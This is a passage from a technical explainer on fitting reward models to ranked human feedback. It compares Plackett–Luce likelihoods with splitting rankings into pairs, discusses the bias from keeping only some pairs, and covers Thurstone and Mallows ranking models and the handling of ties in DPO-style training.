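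A ranking usually carries less than the maximum information because good responses tend to rank higher. If A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, a Plackett–Luce ranking carries 2.24 bits on average, out of a maximum of 2.58. Three separate comparisons of the same responses would carry 2.56 bits. The loss from overlap is small for three responses but grows with the number of responses.

The InstructGPT prompts could have produced anywhere from about 200,000 comparisons, if every ranking had four responses, to 1.2 million, if every ranking had nine. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, and treating them as if they were would make a result's error bars too narrow. It is therefore better to resample whole prompts than single pairs when calculating the error bars.

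The overlap can also spoil a validation set. If "A above B" and "B above C" are in the training data and "A above C" is in the validation data, a model can score well without learning anything general. OpenAI avoided this by assigning all of a customer's prompts to the same part of the data.

### Long and short rankings

If a developer adds up the pair losses for each prompt without averaging them, a ranking of nine outputs contributes 36 terms and a ranking of four contributes six. Prompts with long rankings then dominate training. Dividing each prompt's total by its number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight, so one comparison in a ranking of nine counts a sixth as much as one in a ranking of four.

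Neither choice matches the amount of information in a ranking, which is at most about four times as large for nine responses as for four. The Plackett–Luce loss comes closer. For K responses with equal rewards, it is the natural logarithm of K!, so it is also about four times as large for nine responses as for four.

Dividing by the number of pairs can make a winner's reward rise less when it beats more responses. When all the rewards are equal, each of the winner's K − 1 comparisons pushes its reward up by 1/2. Averaged over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, the push is 1/K, which is 0.11 for a response that beat eight others and 0.25 for one that beat three. Under Plackett–Luce, the pushes are 0.89 and 0.75, so beating more responses raises the reward slightly more.

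Equal weight per prompt can still be a sensible choice. Raters may take less care over long lists, and a developer may want the model to do equally well on every kind of prompt, including those for which raters saw only four responses. But this weighting involves a decision about what to prioritise, as well as keeping the loss to a convenient size.

### Different pushes from the same ranking

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents Plackett–Luce as a way to capture the relative margins between all the responses at once instead of through pairs. In practice, the two methods differ in how far they move each response's reward. The table shows these changes for the ranking A, B, C, first for a reward model that scores all three equally and then for one with worths of 4, 2 and 1. A positive number means the reward rises. The pair losses are summed; averaging them would divide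 every change in the pair-loss rows by three.

| Loss and current rewards | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed pair loss, equal rewards | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Plackett–Luce, equal rewards | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |
| Summed pair loss, worths 4, 2, 1 | +0.53 | 0 | −0.53 |
| Plackett–Luce, worths 4, 2, 1 | +0.43 | +0.05 | −0.48 |

With the pair loss, B's win over C and its defeat by A cancel exactly. With Plackett–Luce, B first loses a choice among three, which it had a one in three chance of winning, and then wins a choice between two, which it had a one in two chance of winning. Because the defeat was more likely than the win, it pushes B down by only 0.33, while the win pushes B up by 0.50. C loses both choices, so it is pushed down more than A is pushed up.

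The asymmetry grows with longer lists. For nine responses with equal rewards, Plackett–Luce pushes the first up by 0.89 and the last down by 1.83. The pushes on first and second place differ by only 0.125, but those on eighth and ninth place differ by 1. With the summed pair loss, the pushes run from +4 to −4 in steps of 1. Early in training, Plackett–Luce therefore separates the worst responses from one another most strongly, which is a drawback if raters order the bottom of the list carelessly.

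If the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, both losses lead to the same worths given enough data. The pairwise frequencies match the Bradley–Terry formula, so the pushes from the pair loss also average to zero at worths of 4, 2 and 1. The two losses differ in how the worths change during training and in how strongly chance variation in the data affects the results. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), Lee, Yi and Oh found that a method of splitting into pairs can need less computation than Plackett–Luce and perform better on the same ranked feedback.

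The losses can disagree even with unlimited data if the rater ranks in some other way. For example, if the rater repeatedly eliminates the worst response, the pair loss still recovers worths of 4, 2 and 1, while Plackett–Luce slightly underestimates the gaps between them.

### Probability spent on cycles

Adding pair losses amounts to multiplying pair probabilities, which gives some probability to cycles, which cannot occur in a ranking. If outputs A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45. The reverse cycle has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, also 4/45, so the two cycles have a combined probability of 17.8 per cent.

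The share is 25 per cent when A, B and C are equally good and approaches zero as the gaps between their rewards widen. For nine equally good responses, only about one in 190,000 of the possible sets of 36 verdicts forms a ranking, so almost all the probability falls on sets that contain a cycle. The summed pair loss is therefore not the negative logarithm of a ranking's probability, and a developer can't compare its value with the Plackett–Luce loss to decide which fits better.

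If a rater compares every pair and starts again after a cycle, the probability of each ranking is its product divided by the total for all the rankings, which is 37/45 in the example. Starting again raises the share of rankings that put A above C from 80 to 86 per cent, and the share that put A above B from 67 to 70 per cent.

Training on these rankings with the ordinary pair loss, which leaves out the division, gives worths of about 6.0, 2.5 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1. With β equal to 1, a language model that started out writing the three responses equally often would write A 64 per cent of the time instead of 57.

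## When does splitting a ranking into pairs give a wrong answer?

Splitting rankings into pairs can make the fitted rewards less accurate through bias or variance. Bias means that the fitted rewards settle on wrong values no matter how many rankings the raters supply. Variance is chance error, which shrinks as rankings accumulate, so a method with higher variance needs more data. A consistent estimator is a fitting method whose answer approaches the true rewards as the data grow.

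If raters follow the Plackett–Luce model and rank every response, using all the pairs causes no bias and only a little extra variance. Keeping only some of the pairs can distort the rewards badly.

### Counting A against C

If A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, the true odds of A ranking above C are 4 to 1. The probabilities of the six possible rankings are all multiples of 1/105, so a set of 105 rankings can match them exactly. The table groups these 105 rankings by the places of A and C.

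| Places of A and C | A above C | C above A | Odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 20 (A, C, B) | 10 (C, A, B) | 2 |
| First and third | 40 (A, B, C) | 5 (C, B, A) | 8 |
| Second and third | 24 (B, A, C) | 6 (B, C, A) | 4 |

A developer who uses all the pairs counts 84 wins for A and 21 for C, which gives the correct odds of 4. Comparing only the winner with each of the other responses leaves out the rankings that B won, but the odds are still 4 (60 wins to 15). The odds are wrong if the developer compares only the best response with the worst, which gives 8 (40 to 5), or only neighbours, which gives 2.75 (44 to 16).

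The wrong answers arise because the ranking affects which pairs the developer keeps. After the rater picks A first, A and C form a best-against-worst pair only if B beats C, which happens two times in three. After the rater picks C first, they do so only if B beats A, which happens one time in three. The developer therefore keeps A's wins at twice the rate of C's, and the odds of A beating C double from 4 to 8. If the developer keeps first-against-second pairs instead, the effect reverses and the odds halve to 2. When the developer counts both kinds of pair, the two distortions cancel.

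Best-against-worst pairs also give odds of 3.3 for A against B and 2.4 for B against C. Worths of 8, 2.4 and 1 fit all three results exactly, so the developer can't detect the problem from the fit. No set of worths fits the neighbouring pairs exactly, but the closest is about 2.9, 1.8 and 1. With β equal to 1, a language model that started out writing the three responses equally often would write A 70 per cent of the time after training on best-against-worst pairs and 51 per cent after training on neighbouring pairs. The correct figure is 57 per cent.

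### Keeping the highest- and lowest-scored responses

Developers who prepare pairs for DPO often sample several responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model or another language model, and keep only the highest- and lowest-scored. If the scores contain random errors of the kind Plackett–Luce assumes, this is the best-against-worst split. The pair then exaggerates the gap, because the top response was selected partly for being overrated and the bottom one partly for being underrated. If the scorer instead gives the same text the same score every time, the higher-scored response always wins, so the comparison results contain no information about the size of the gap.

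The exaggeration grows with the number of responses. For responses of nearly equal quality, the Plackett–Luce formula implies that best-against-worst pairs multiply the gaps between rewards by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)

This sum is 1.5 for three responses, 1.8 for four and 2.7 for nine. Using only neighbouring pairs multiplies the gaps by the same sum divided by K − 1, which is 0.75 for three responses and 0.34 for nine. Bao and colleagues kept the four neighbouring comparisons among five hypotheses, so they would have shrunk the gaps by about half if their scientists had judged this way.

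Best-against-worst pairs stretch the reward gaps unevenly. In the example, they multiply the gap between A and B by 1.7 and the gap between B and C by 1.3. Prompts with different numbers of responses also end up on different scales. Stretching every gap equally would do little harm, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, which developers tune anyway.

### Which sets of pairs are safe?

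Hossein Azari Soufiani and colleagues worked out in 2013 and 2014 which sets of pairs give consistent estimates from Plackett–Luce rankings. Khetan and Oh (2016) restate the condition in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*. A developer who compares the response at a given rank with any lower-ranked response must compare it with every lower-ranked response. Any other set of pairs gives wrong rewards for at least some true worths.

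The condition follows from Luce's axiom. Each place in the ranking is a choice among the responses that remain, and whenever A and C both remain, the rater is four times as likely to pick A as C. If the developer compares each chosen response with everything left, the win between A and C goes to whichever of the two the rater picks first, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of A. If the developer leaves out some of the comparisons, a win counts only if the later choices turn out a certain way.

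Comparing every response with the one in last place fails the test, although it looks like the reverse of comparing the winner with the rest. It compares first place with third but not with second. In the example, C comes last in 64 of the 105 rankings and A in 11, so the odds for A against C come out at 5.8.

All the comparisons between the output in one place and those ranked below it also need the same weight. If a developer doubles the weight of pairs two places apart, because a larger difference in rank seems to be stronger evidence, the count for A against C becomes 124 to 26 and the odds rise to 4.8. The weight can differ from one place to another, so a developer can count the choice of the winner more heavily than the later choices without causing bias.

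These restrictions apply to pairs chosen by their place in the ranking. Pairs chosen before the rater ranks anything are safe, because the choice cannot depend on the result. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) studies one such scheme, which divides the responses at random into pairs that do not overlap. Nine responses give four comparisons and leave one response over, and under Plackett–Luce the four results are independent of one another. A developer who wants fewer pairs to limit overfitting would do better to draw them at random than to keep pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

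### Rankings with gaps

Using all the pairs gives the right answer only if the ranking is complete or orders the best few responses. Suppose a rater reports only which of three responses is the worst. If the rater picks C, then A and B both beat C. But because both comparisons are with last place, a developer who uses them gets odds of 5.8 for A against C instead of 4. Dropping one of the comparisons doesn't help, because each gives a wrong answer on its own.

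The Plackett–Luce likelihood can handle an answer that says only that C comes last. The probability of that answer is the sum of the probabilities of the orders ABC and BAC, which is 64/105. The number of orders to add up grows quickly with the length of the list. If C comes last of nine, the other eight outputs have 40,320 possible orders.

Khetan and Oh avoid that sum by looking for separators. A separator is a response that the rater's answer ranks against every other response, with at least one below it. The developer keeps only the comparisons between a separator and the responses below it. In their example, a rater places six responses, with a first, e fifth and f last. The rater puts b, c and d between a and e, and among those three says only that b is better than c. This answer implies 13 comparisons. The separators are a and e, so the developer keeps a's wins over the other five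 and e's win over f, and discards the remaining seven.

They then weight each comparison by one over the number of responses below the separator. Each of a's five wins gets a weight of 1/5, and e's single win gets a weight of 1. Each choice the rater made therefore has the same total weight, much as the Plackett–Luce loss has one term per choice. Weighting all comparisons equally is also consistent, but less precise.

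The researchers tested this on simulated Plackett–Luce data with 1,024 items. Each simulated person saw 128 of them and gave an answer with eight separators at random places. The squared error of the weighted method fell in inverse proportion to the number of people. A second method, which used the same number of comparisons drawn at random from all those the answers implied, did not converge to the true rewards. With little data, though, a biased method can be more accurate because its chance errors may be smaller, so consistency alone is not a sufficient reason to choose a method.

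Discarding comparisons can make the estimate less accurate. When a person reports only which item belongs in place p, Khetan and Oh find that splitting can increase the squared error by a factor of about p compared with the theoretical minimum, but it avoids summing over (p − 1)! orderings.

Ties can create the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues let raters tie responses and dropped the tied pairs. If A and B tie for first place above C, the remaining comparisons are A over C and B over C, the same as when the rater names only the worst response. We can't use the theorem to work out how much harm this does, because it assumes that the developer fixes the pattern of each answer in advance. Raters presumably tie responses that seem close, so the pattern itself contains information about the responses.

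### How many more rankings do pairs require?

Zhu and colleagues compared the full Plackett–Luce likelihood with splitting each ranking into all its pairs, the method used for InstructGPT. They assumed a linear reward, in which a fixed function turns each prompt and response into d numbers and training fits one weight to each number. In a language model, this corresponds to training only the last layer. If raters follow Plackett–Luce, both methods converge to the true weights. With enough data, the full likelihood has the smaller variance, because no consistent method of this general type can beat maximum likelihood when the model is correct.

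The theorem does not give the size of the difference, but we can calculate it when the responses are equally good. Individual rankings push the fitted rewards at random, while the average over rankings pulls them back toward their true values. The variance of the fitted rewards is the mean square of the random pushes divided by the square of the strength of the pull.

When three responses are equally good, splitting rankings into pairs requires about 4 per cent more rankings than Plackett–Luce to estimate the rewards with the same precision. After each ranking, the summed pair loss pushes the rewards by +1, 0 and −1. The squares add up to 2, or 1 for each of the two independent differences among three rewards. The average pull back towards equal rewards is 0.75 per unit of distance, so the variance of the estimate is 1/0.75², or 1.78, divided by the number of rankings. Plackett–Luce pushes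 the rewards by +0.67, +0.17 and −0.83. The mean square and the pull are both 0.58, so the variance is 1/0.58, or 1.71, divided by the number of rankings.

For K equal responses, splitting into all pairs multiplies the number of rankings required by

4(K + 1)(K − H) / (3K(K − 1)), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

This factor never exceeds 4/3. The table, calculated in the same way, shows how many rankings each consistent method needs to match 100 rankings fitted with the full likelihood.

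| Method | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 104 | 106 | 114 |
| All pairs, with Khetan and Oh's weights | 102 | 103 | 103 |
| Random pairs that do not overlap | 233 | 192 | 309 |
| Winner against each of the rest | 175 | 256 | 694 |

The numbers change somewhat when the responses differ in quality. With worths of 4, 2 and 1, using all pairs takes about 5 per cent more rankings than the full likelihood to measure the gap between A and C equally well. This is a small drawback compared with the bias from keeping only the best and worst. Comparing the winner with each of the rest is unbiased but discards most of a long ranking.

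Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation with rankings of four and nine responses, sample sizes from 10 to 500, and features and true weights drawn from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The error of both methods fell as the sample size grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the difference was larger for nine responses than for four, as the formula predicts.

The same calculation shows how far off the error bars are when a developer treats the pairs as independent. If the K responses are equally good, the true variance of the all-pairs estimate is (K + 1)/3 times the variance that ordinary pairwise software reports. For rankings of nine responses, the error bars should be 1.8 times as wide.

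### What the error bounds do and do not show

Besides the large-sample result, Zhu and colleagues prove bounds for any number of rankings n. With high probability, the error of the all-pairs method is at most a constant times √(d/n), plus a small adjustable term. The bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root, which makes it 81 times as large when K, the number of responses, is nine.

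These upper bounds don't show that splitting is safer, because the actual error may be far smaller than the bound. The researchers think the factor of K⁴ probably comes from a loose proof, and their own simulation suggests that splitting is less safe. The all-pairs bound also doesn't shrink as K grows, so it doesn't show that ranking nine responses is any better than comparing two.

Hajek and colleagues studied how much data it takes to estimate the rewards of n items when each person ranks only a few. They count a person who ranks K items as K assignments. The number of assignments must grow at least in proportion to n, whatever the method. If people receive items at random, a number proportional to n log n is enough. This holds whether the method uses the full likelihood of each ranking or splits it into all pairs or into random pairs that do not overlap.

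The three methods can therefore differ only by limited factors, but these bounds can't be used to rank them either. When the items are nearly equal in quality, the constants in the bounds are about 45 for the full likelihood, 16 for all pairs and 23 for pairs that do not overlap, even though the full likelihood is the most accurate method.

In their simulation, the researchers generated between 16 and 128 complete rankings of 1,024 items, cut each into shorter lists with no items in common, and fitted the rewards by maximum likelihood. Going from whole rankings to pairs increased the squared error about fourfold when all the items were equally good, and about sixfold when the rewards were spread evenly between −2 and 2. No item appeared in more than one pair from the same ranking, so most of the ranking's comparisons were lost. Using all the pairs avoids most of this increase in error.

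*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) models people with different tastes by assuming that a few hidden traits explain everyone's preferences. It proves that having each person rank K items reduces the required sample by a factor of about K. A ranking is worth roughly K separate comparisons, far fewer than the K(K − 1)/2 pairs it contains. The theorem requires K to be at least 24, which is longer than the lists that raters of language models usually see. For short lists of equally good responses, the variances above imply that a ranking is worth 2(K − H) independent comparisons, or 3.8 for four responses and 12.3 for nine.

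Reward models face a further difficulty because raters never compare responses to different prompts. Negahban and colleagues simulated a similar case with 360 people and 360 items, where the items were split into groups and people only compared items within the same group. With 16,384 comparisons in total, fitting each group separately became less accurate as the number of groups increased. Fitting all the groups together kept the error roughly steady, because a person's choices in one group helped predict their preferences in the others. A reward model might benefit in the same way if the qualities people like in answers about cooking also matter in answers about law.

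In another simulation, with 300 people and 300 items, the comparisons formed two clusters joined by a single pair. When the items in one cluster were better overall, the fitted rewards had much larger errors than when every pair was equally likely to appear. The number of comparisons is a poor guide to accuracy if few of them connect different parts of the data.

### When raters do not follow Plackett–Luce

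Training on all pairs can give the right rewards even when the Plackett–Luce model is wrong. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the true rewards minimise the all-pairs loss. The average loss for a pair is the unpredictability of the rater's verdict, which no reward model can remove, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability and the fitted one. The divergence is zero only when the two probabilities agree, so the true rewards minimise the loss for each pair. They also minimise the total, because averages add up in the same way whether or not the pairs overlap.

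Although the researchers assume Plackett–Luce, this argument uses only the probabilities of the pairs. Statisticians call the product of probabilities for parts of the data, here the pairs, a composite likelihood. The method requires that each pair follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the developer select the pairs without regard to the result. It makes no assumption about how the rater arrives at the ranking.

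Splitting a ranking into pairs can give a wrong answer when the rater ranks by repeatedly eliminating the worst response. Using all pairs still recovers the right worths, but pairing only the winner with each other response gives odds of 5.8 for A against C, because this rater puts A first in 64 of 105 rankings and C first in 11.

Using all pairs also works when the outputs include a near-copy of A that the rater always ranks next to A. If A beats B two times in three, A and its near-copy each get twice the worth of B. The Plackett–Luce likelihood exaggerates this gap, and using only the pairs that include the winner erases it.

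Fatigue has the opposite effect. If the rater's errors double after the first choice, A ranks above C 76 per cent of the time. Using all pairs then gives odds of about 3.2. Comparing only the winner with the rest still gives 4, though that method isn't right for every rater either.

If raters follow Plackett–Luce, fitting the full likelihood, all pairs, or only the winner's pairs should give the same rewards, apart from chance. A developer can check this by fitting all three and resampling whole prompts to see whether the differences are too large to be chance. A clear disagreement shows that something is wrong with the model, though agreement doesn't prove it right.

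Khetan and Oh tested several methods on 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They scored each method by how well its fitted order agreed with the individual rankings, from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. The Plackett–Luce likelihood and their weighted pairs both scored 0.309. Sorting the items by Borda score, the average rate at which an item ranks above the others, scored 0.315. When they kept only the order of each person's top five, the likelihood scored 0.217, the weighted pairs 0.200 and the Borda score 0.295.

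The top-five result may mean that sushi rankings don't follow the model, but the researchers note that none of these methods necessarily maximises this measure. When every rater ranks all of the same items, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the pairs with equal weights always gives the same order as the Borda score. That order is therefore meaningful whatever model the raters follow, even if the sizes of the gaps between scores are not.

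### When the reward is a large network

The result about unlimited data doesn't require a linear reward, so it covers large networks that can represent the true rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find those rewards. For a nonlinear reward function and a limited number of comparisons, Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound with a term that depends on the function's curvature and doesn't shrink as the data grow. They leave open whether a better proof could remove this term.

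When a network can't match every pair probability, which pairs it fits best depends on the loss. Giving more weight to the winner's comparisons makes the network fit the top of the list more closely and the bottom less closely. Weights that would affect only the variance if the model were correct can therefore change the final rewards when it isn't.

Estimating rewards well on average may also not be enough to train a good language model. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which picking the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. Some responses appear in too few comparisons, and the developer may pick one of them because its fitted reward is too high. With a more cautious rule that lowers the scores of responses that are rare in the data, the loss shrinks in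 proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The researchers see this as a justification for the penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference model during training.

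## Which other models of ranking are available, and what do they assume instead?

The Plackett–Luce model assumes that a rater's errors follow a Gumbel distribution, are independent and stay the same size at every step. It also does not allow ties. Other models relax one or more of these assumptions but usually require more computation. Some of them give nearly the same results as Plackett–Luce for responses A, B and C, so the extra computation is worthwhile only if raters depart from Plackett–Luce in the way the other model describes.

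### Normal errors

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the oldest of these models in 1927. The rater's impression of each response is its average quality u plus a normally distributed error, and the rater sorts the responses by impression. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the formula for two responses as

P(A beats B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

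Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and σ(A) and σ(B) are the standard deviations of the two errors.

For responses of similar quality, the shape of the error distribution hardly matters. If all the errors have the same standard deviation, and the rater prefers A to B and B to C two times in three, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent under Bradley–Terry. The ranking A, B, C has probability 0.380 instead of 0.381. Even a developer who knew the rates for A against B and B against C exactly would need roughly 20,000 comparisons of A with C to tell the models apart.

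Letting σ differ between responses matters more. A joke that half of all raters love and half hate has a very large σ. If it is shown with two plain answers of the same average quality, it ranks first about half the time and last about half the time, which Plackett–Luce cannot reproduce. The joke still beats each plain answer half the time, so in this case only rankings reveal its σ.

Thurstone's model can also allow the errors of similar responses to be correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of A and B, the denominator becomes √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)). Shared errors cancel when the rater compares the two, so small differences become easier to see. A rater who would choose A over B 67 per cent of the time if the errors were uncorrelated chooses it 91 per cent of the time when ρ = 0.9.

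Correlated errors also solve the problem of near-copies. When A and its near-copy A′ are in a list with B, B should still rank first a third of the time. With independent normal errors, B ranks first only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent under Plackett–Luce. If the errors of A and A′ have a correlation of 0.9, B ranks first 29 per cent of the time, and with a correlation of 1 it does so the correct 33 per cent of the time.

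The drawback is that the model is hard to compute. Zhao and Xia write the probability of a ranking of K responses as K nested integrals. If the errors are independent, a computer can evaluate the integrals one at a time on a grid of values. This doesn't work if the errors are correlated, and researchers rarely fitted the model to rankings of more than four options until a practical sampling method appeared in 1999. Nine responses also have 36 correlations to estimate. Raters usually see a given set of texts only once or a few times, so a developer would have to predict the correlations from the texts.

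Zhao and Xia avoid the nested integrals by splitting rankings into pairs, each of which needs only Φ. For errors with a symmetric distribution, such as the normal, they advise weighting all pairs equally. Comparing only the winner with the rest is safe under Plackett–Luce but not under this model. In the example, A ranks first 4.9 times as often as C, although A beats C with odds of only 4.1 to 1. On simulated rankings with normal errors, their method was faster and more precise than an earlier one.

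Raters may also differ in how carefully they judge. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) gives each rater an accuracy γ, so that the probability of preferring A to B is Φ(γ × difference in score). If a rater of usual accuracy prefers A to B 67 per cent of the time, a rater with half that accuracy does so 59 per cent of the time. Fitting the model takes little compute, but the developer must have recorded who made each judgement.

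Recent work on reward models drops the fixed error curve. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* uses a neural network to describe the whole distribution of a response's reward, without assuming a bell curve or any other fixed shape. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a probabilistic reward model. Both methods are derived for pairs, so a developer with whole rankings would still have to split them into pairs or compute the integrals.

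### Distance from a central ranking

The Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957, does without rewards. It assumes one central ranking, and other rankings become less likely the further they lie from it:

P(ranking) = q^d / (sum of q^d over all K! rankings)

The distance d is usually the Kendall distance, the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. If the central ranking is A, B, C, the ranking B, A, C has a distance of 1 and C, B, A has a distance of 3. The dispersion parameter q lies between 0 and 1, and each disagreement multiplies a ranking's probability by q. Raters therefore nearly always reproduce the central ranking when q is close to 0 and rank almost at random when q is close to 1.

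For the Kendall distance, the sum in the denominator simplifies to the product of (1 + q + … + q^(i−1)) for i from 1 to K. With three responses and q = 0.5, the product is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, so the central ranking has probability 1/2.625, or 0.381.

Computation is harder when people see only some of the items in the central ranking, because the probability of each choice is then a sum over many rankings. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, report that the best earlier method takes about n² log n steps to compute choice probabilities for n items, and that nobody had an effective way to fit the model to such choices.

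They solve this by changing the distance. Their reverse major index (RMJ) looks only at neighbours in the rater's ranking. Whenever two neighbours are in the wrong order, it adds the number of responses ranked below the upper one. With three responses, a wrong order in the first two places adds 2 and a wrong order in the last two adds 1. Mistakes near the top therefore count for more. With this distance, the probability of choosing a response from a set of M is

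P(choice) = q^(j−1) / (1 + q + … + q^(M−1))

where j is the response's place in the central ranking among the M responses shown.

With q = 0.5, Mallows-RMJ gives A, B and C probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of being chosen as the best of three, as in the Plackett–Luce example with worths 4, 2 and 1. If B is not on the list, A beats C with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3, under Mallows-RMJ, but 4/5 under Plackett–Luce. Mallows-RMJ gives every pair the same odds, 2 to 1, however good or bad the responses are, because two responses compared on their own are always neighbours.

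The table compares the probabilities of all six rankings. Thurstone's model has equal, independent errors and the same gaps as before.

| Ranking | Plackett–Luce | Thurstone | Mallows (Kendall) | Mallows-RMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.095 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.095 | 0.190 |
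| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.074 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| A above C in total | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.762 | 0.667 |

In the last column, a Mallows-RMJ rater who has put B first puts C second twice as often as A, even though A is the best response in the central ranking. This is because the order B, C, A has only one pair of neighbours in the wrong order, and that pair is at the bottom, so the distance is small. It is hard to imagine a person ranking like this, which makes the model less believable for longer rankings, though best-only choices are unaffected. Feng and Tang say that theory alone doesn't show which distance is better.

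The researchers fitted Mallows-RMJ and other models to 4,000 people's favourites from one or three sets of sushi, then predicted 1,000 other people's favourites from many other sets. Mallows-RMJ predicted these better than Plackett–Luce or an approximate fit of the ordinary Mallows model. Fitting the central ranking is a hard search problem, but for 100 kinds of sushi the computer came within 2 per cent of the optimum after about 21 minutes of setup and 4 of solving. The researchers warn that the model suits people who broadly agree on one ranking, and they use mixtures of several central rankings for people who don't.

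### What happens to irrelevant alternatives and wrong labels?

Mallows-RMJ violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds of choosing A over C are 4 to 1 when B is on the list and 2 to 1 when it is not. Real raters may well violate the axiom too, but not necessarily in this way. With the near-copy A′ on the list, the central ranking is A, A′, B, and B ranks first only one time in seven, which is further from the correct one in three than Plackett–Luce's one in five.

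The fixed odds are more useful when some labels are wrong, because a single mistake distorts the rewards much less. Suppose a reward model gives A a worth 1,000 times that of a fourth response, D, and a rater clicks on D by mistake. The loss for this label is 6.9 under Bradley–Terry. It is 11.6 under Thurstone's model with the errors used above, because the tails of a normal curve are thin. Under Mallows-RMJ with q = 0.5 it is 1.1, the same as for any other choice of the lower-ranked response.

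The same property prevents the model from representing some choices as more obvious than others. If raters prefer A to D 999 times in 1,000, Mallows-RMJ with q = 0.5 still predicts that preference only two times in three. Lowering q would fit the choice between A and D, but the model would then predict the same near-certainty for A over B.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, apply the model to language models. They treat the order of the rewards as the central ranking, which creates a difficulty, because the loss jumps when two responses swap places and is flat everywhere else. Training needs a slope, so they replace the jump with a logistic curve. For a pair, the loss becomes

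loss = −log q(x) × σ(r(rejected) − r(preferred))

This loss has its largest gradient when the two rewards are equal. If the rater prefers an output that the model considers worth a thousandth as much as the other, the gradient on each reward has a magnitude below 0.001, compared with 0.999 under Bradley–Terry. A wrong label on an obvious pair is therefore almost harmless, but a correct label also does little to fix a confident mistake by the model. Tang and Feng suggest that robustness to noise may explain why Mallows-RMJ did well in their training experiments.

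The parameter q(x) can differ from prompt to prompt. Tang and Feng estimate it from the language model's uncertainty about the next word, following an earlier method for pairs. When the model is nearly certain how each response will continue, they give the prompt more weight, on the assumption that raters agree. This takes little extra computation, since the model computes those probabilities anyway. But the model's uncertainty may not match the disagreement among raters. For example, a model can assign high probability to each next word in an answer to a political question on which raters strongly disagree.

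For a top-k ranking, the RMJ distance compares each ranked response except the last only with the next one, and compares the last with every unranked response. If the best two of five responses are ranked, a disagreement about the order of first and second place adds 4 to the distance, and each unranked response that should have ranked above second place adds 1.

### Raters who stop paying attention

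Many raters probably order the top of a list carefully and the bottom carelessly. RMJ gives more weight to mistakes at the top but doesn't let attention fade as a separate matter. A simple extension of Plackett–Luce does, by multiplying all the rewards by an attention factor a(i) at step i:

P(choice at step i) = exp(a(i) × r(chosen)) / (sum of exp(a(i) × r) over the remaining responses)

The first factor is fixed at 1, and a smaller factor means noisier choices. The formula is no harder to compute than Plackett–Luce, and a ranking of nine needs only seven extra numbers, which all prompts can share.

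The rater whose errors double after the first choice has a(2) = 0.5. This rater favours B over C by 2 to 1 in first choices, but only by 1.4 to 1 when choosing second place. Comparing the two odds reveals the factor, because 1.4 is about the square root of 2. A developer who ignores the change and fits ordinary Plackett–Luce gets worths of about 3.0, 1.6 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1. Giving the second choice less weight in the loss reduces this error but doesn't remove it, since the fit still treats the choice as if the rater had made it carefully. A low factor needn't mean fatigue, because raters with different tastes might produce a similar pattern.

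One can also discard the ranks the rater filled in carelessly and fit the model only to the top ones. In this example, the first choices alone give the correct worths. Discarding ranks makes the estimates less precise, however. If nine responses are equally good and the rater is careful throughout, 235 rankings cut to the top three give the same precision as 100 complete ones. The loss is smaller when the rater is careless in the lower ranks, because doubling the size of the errors cuts the information in a choice between equally good responses to a quarter.

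The unranked responses must stay in the denominators, because keeping only the top two and treating them as an ordinary pair makes the gaps in worth look smaller than they are. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* gives an example with three items of worth 14, 5 and 1. The second item should beat the third 83 per cent of the time, but it wins only 56 per cent of the pairs in which those two items are the top two.

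Tang and Feng used five responses per prompt and found no clear gain from ordering more than the best two. A reward model supplied the rankings, so human fatigue can't explain this result.

### Ties

Developers usually discard ties, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Meta's Llama 3 team also discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO. This wastes judgements that the developer has paid for, since a tie indicates that the two responses are close.

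A simple alternative is half-labels, which count a tie as half a win for each response. If d is the reward difference r(A) − r(B), the loss for a tie is −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d). This loss is smallest when the rewards are equal, so training on a tie moves them closer together.

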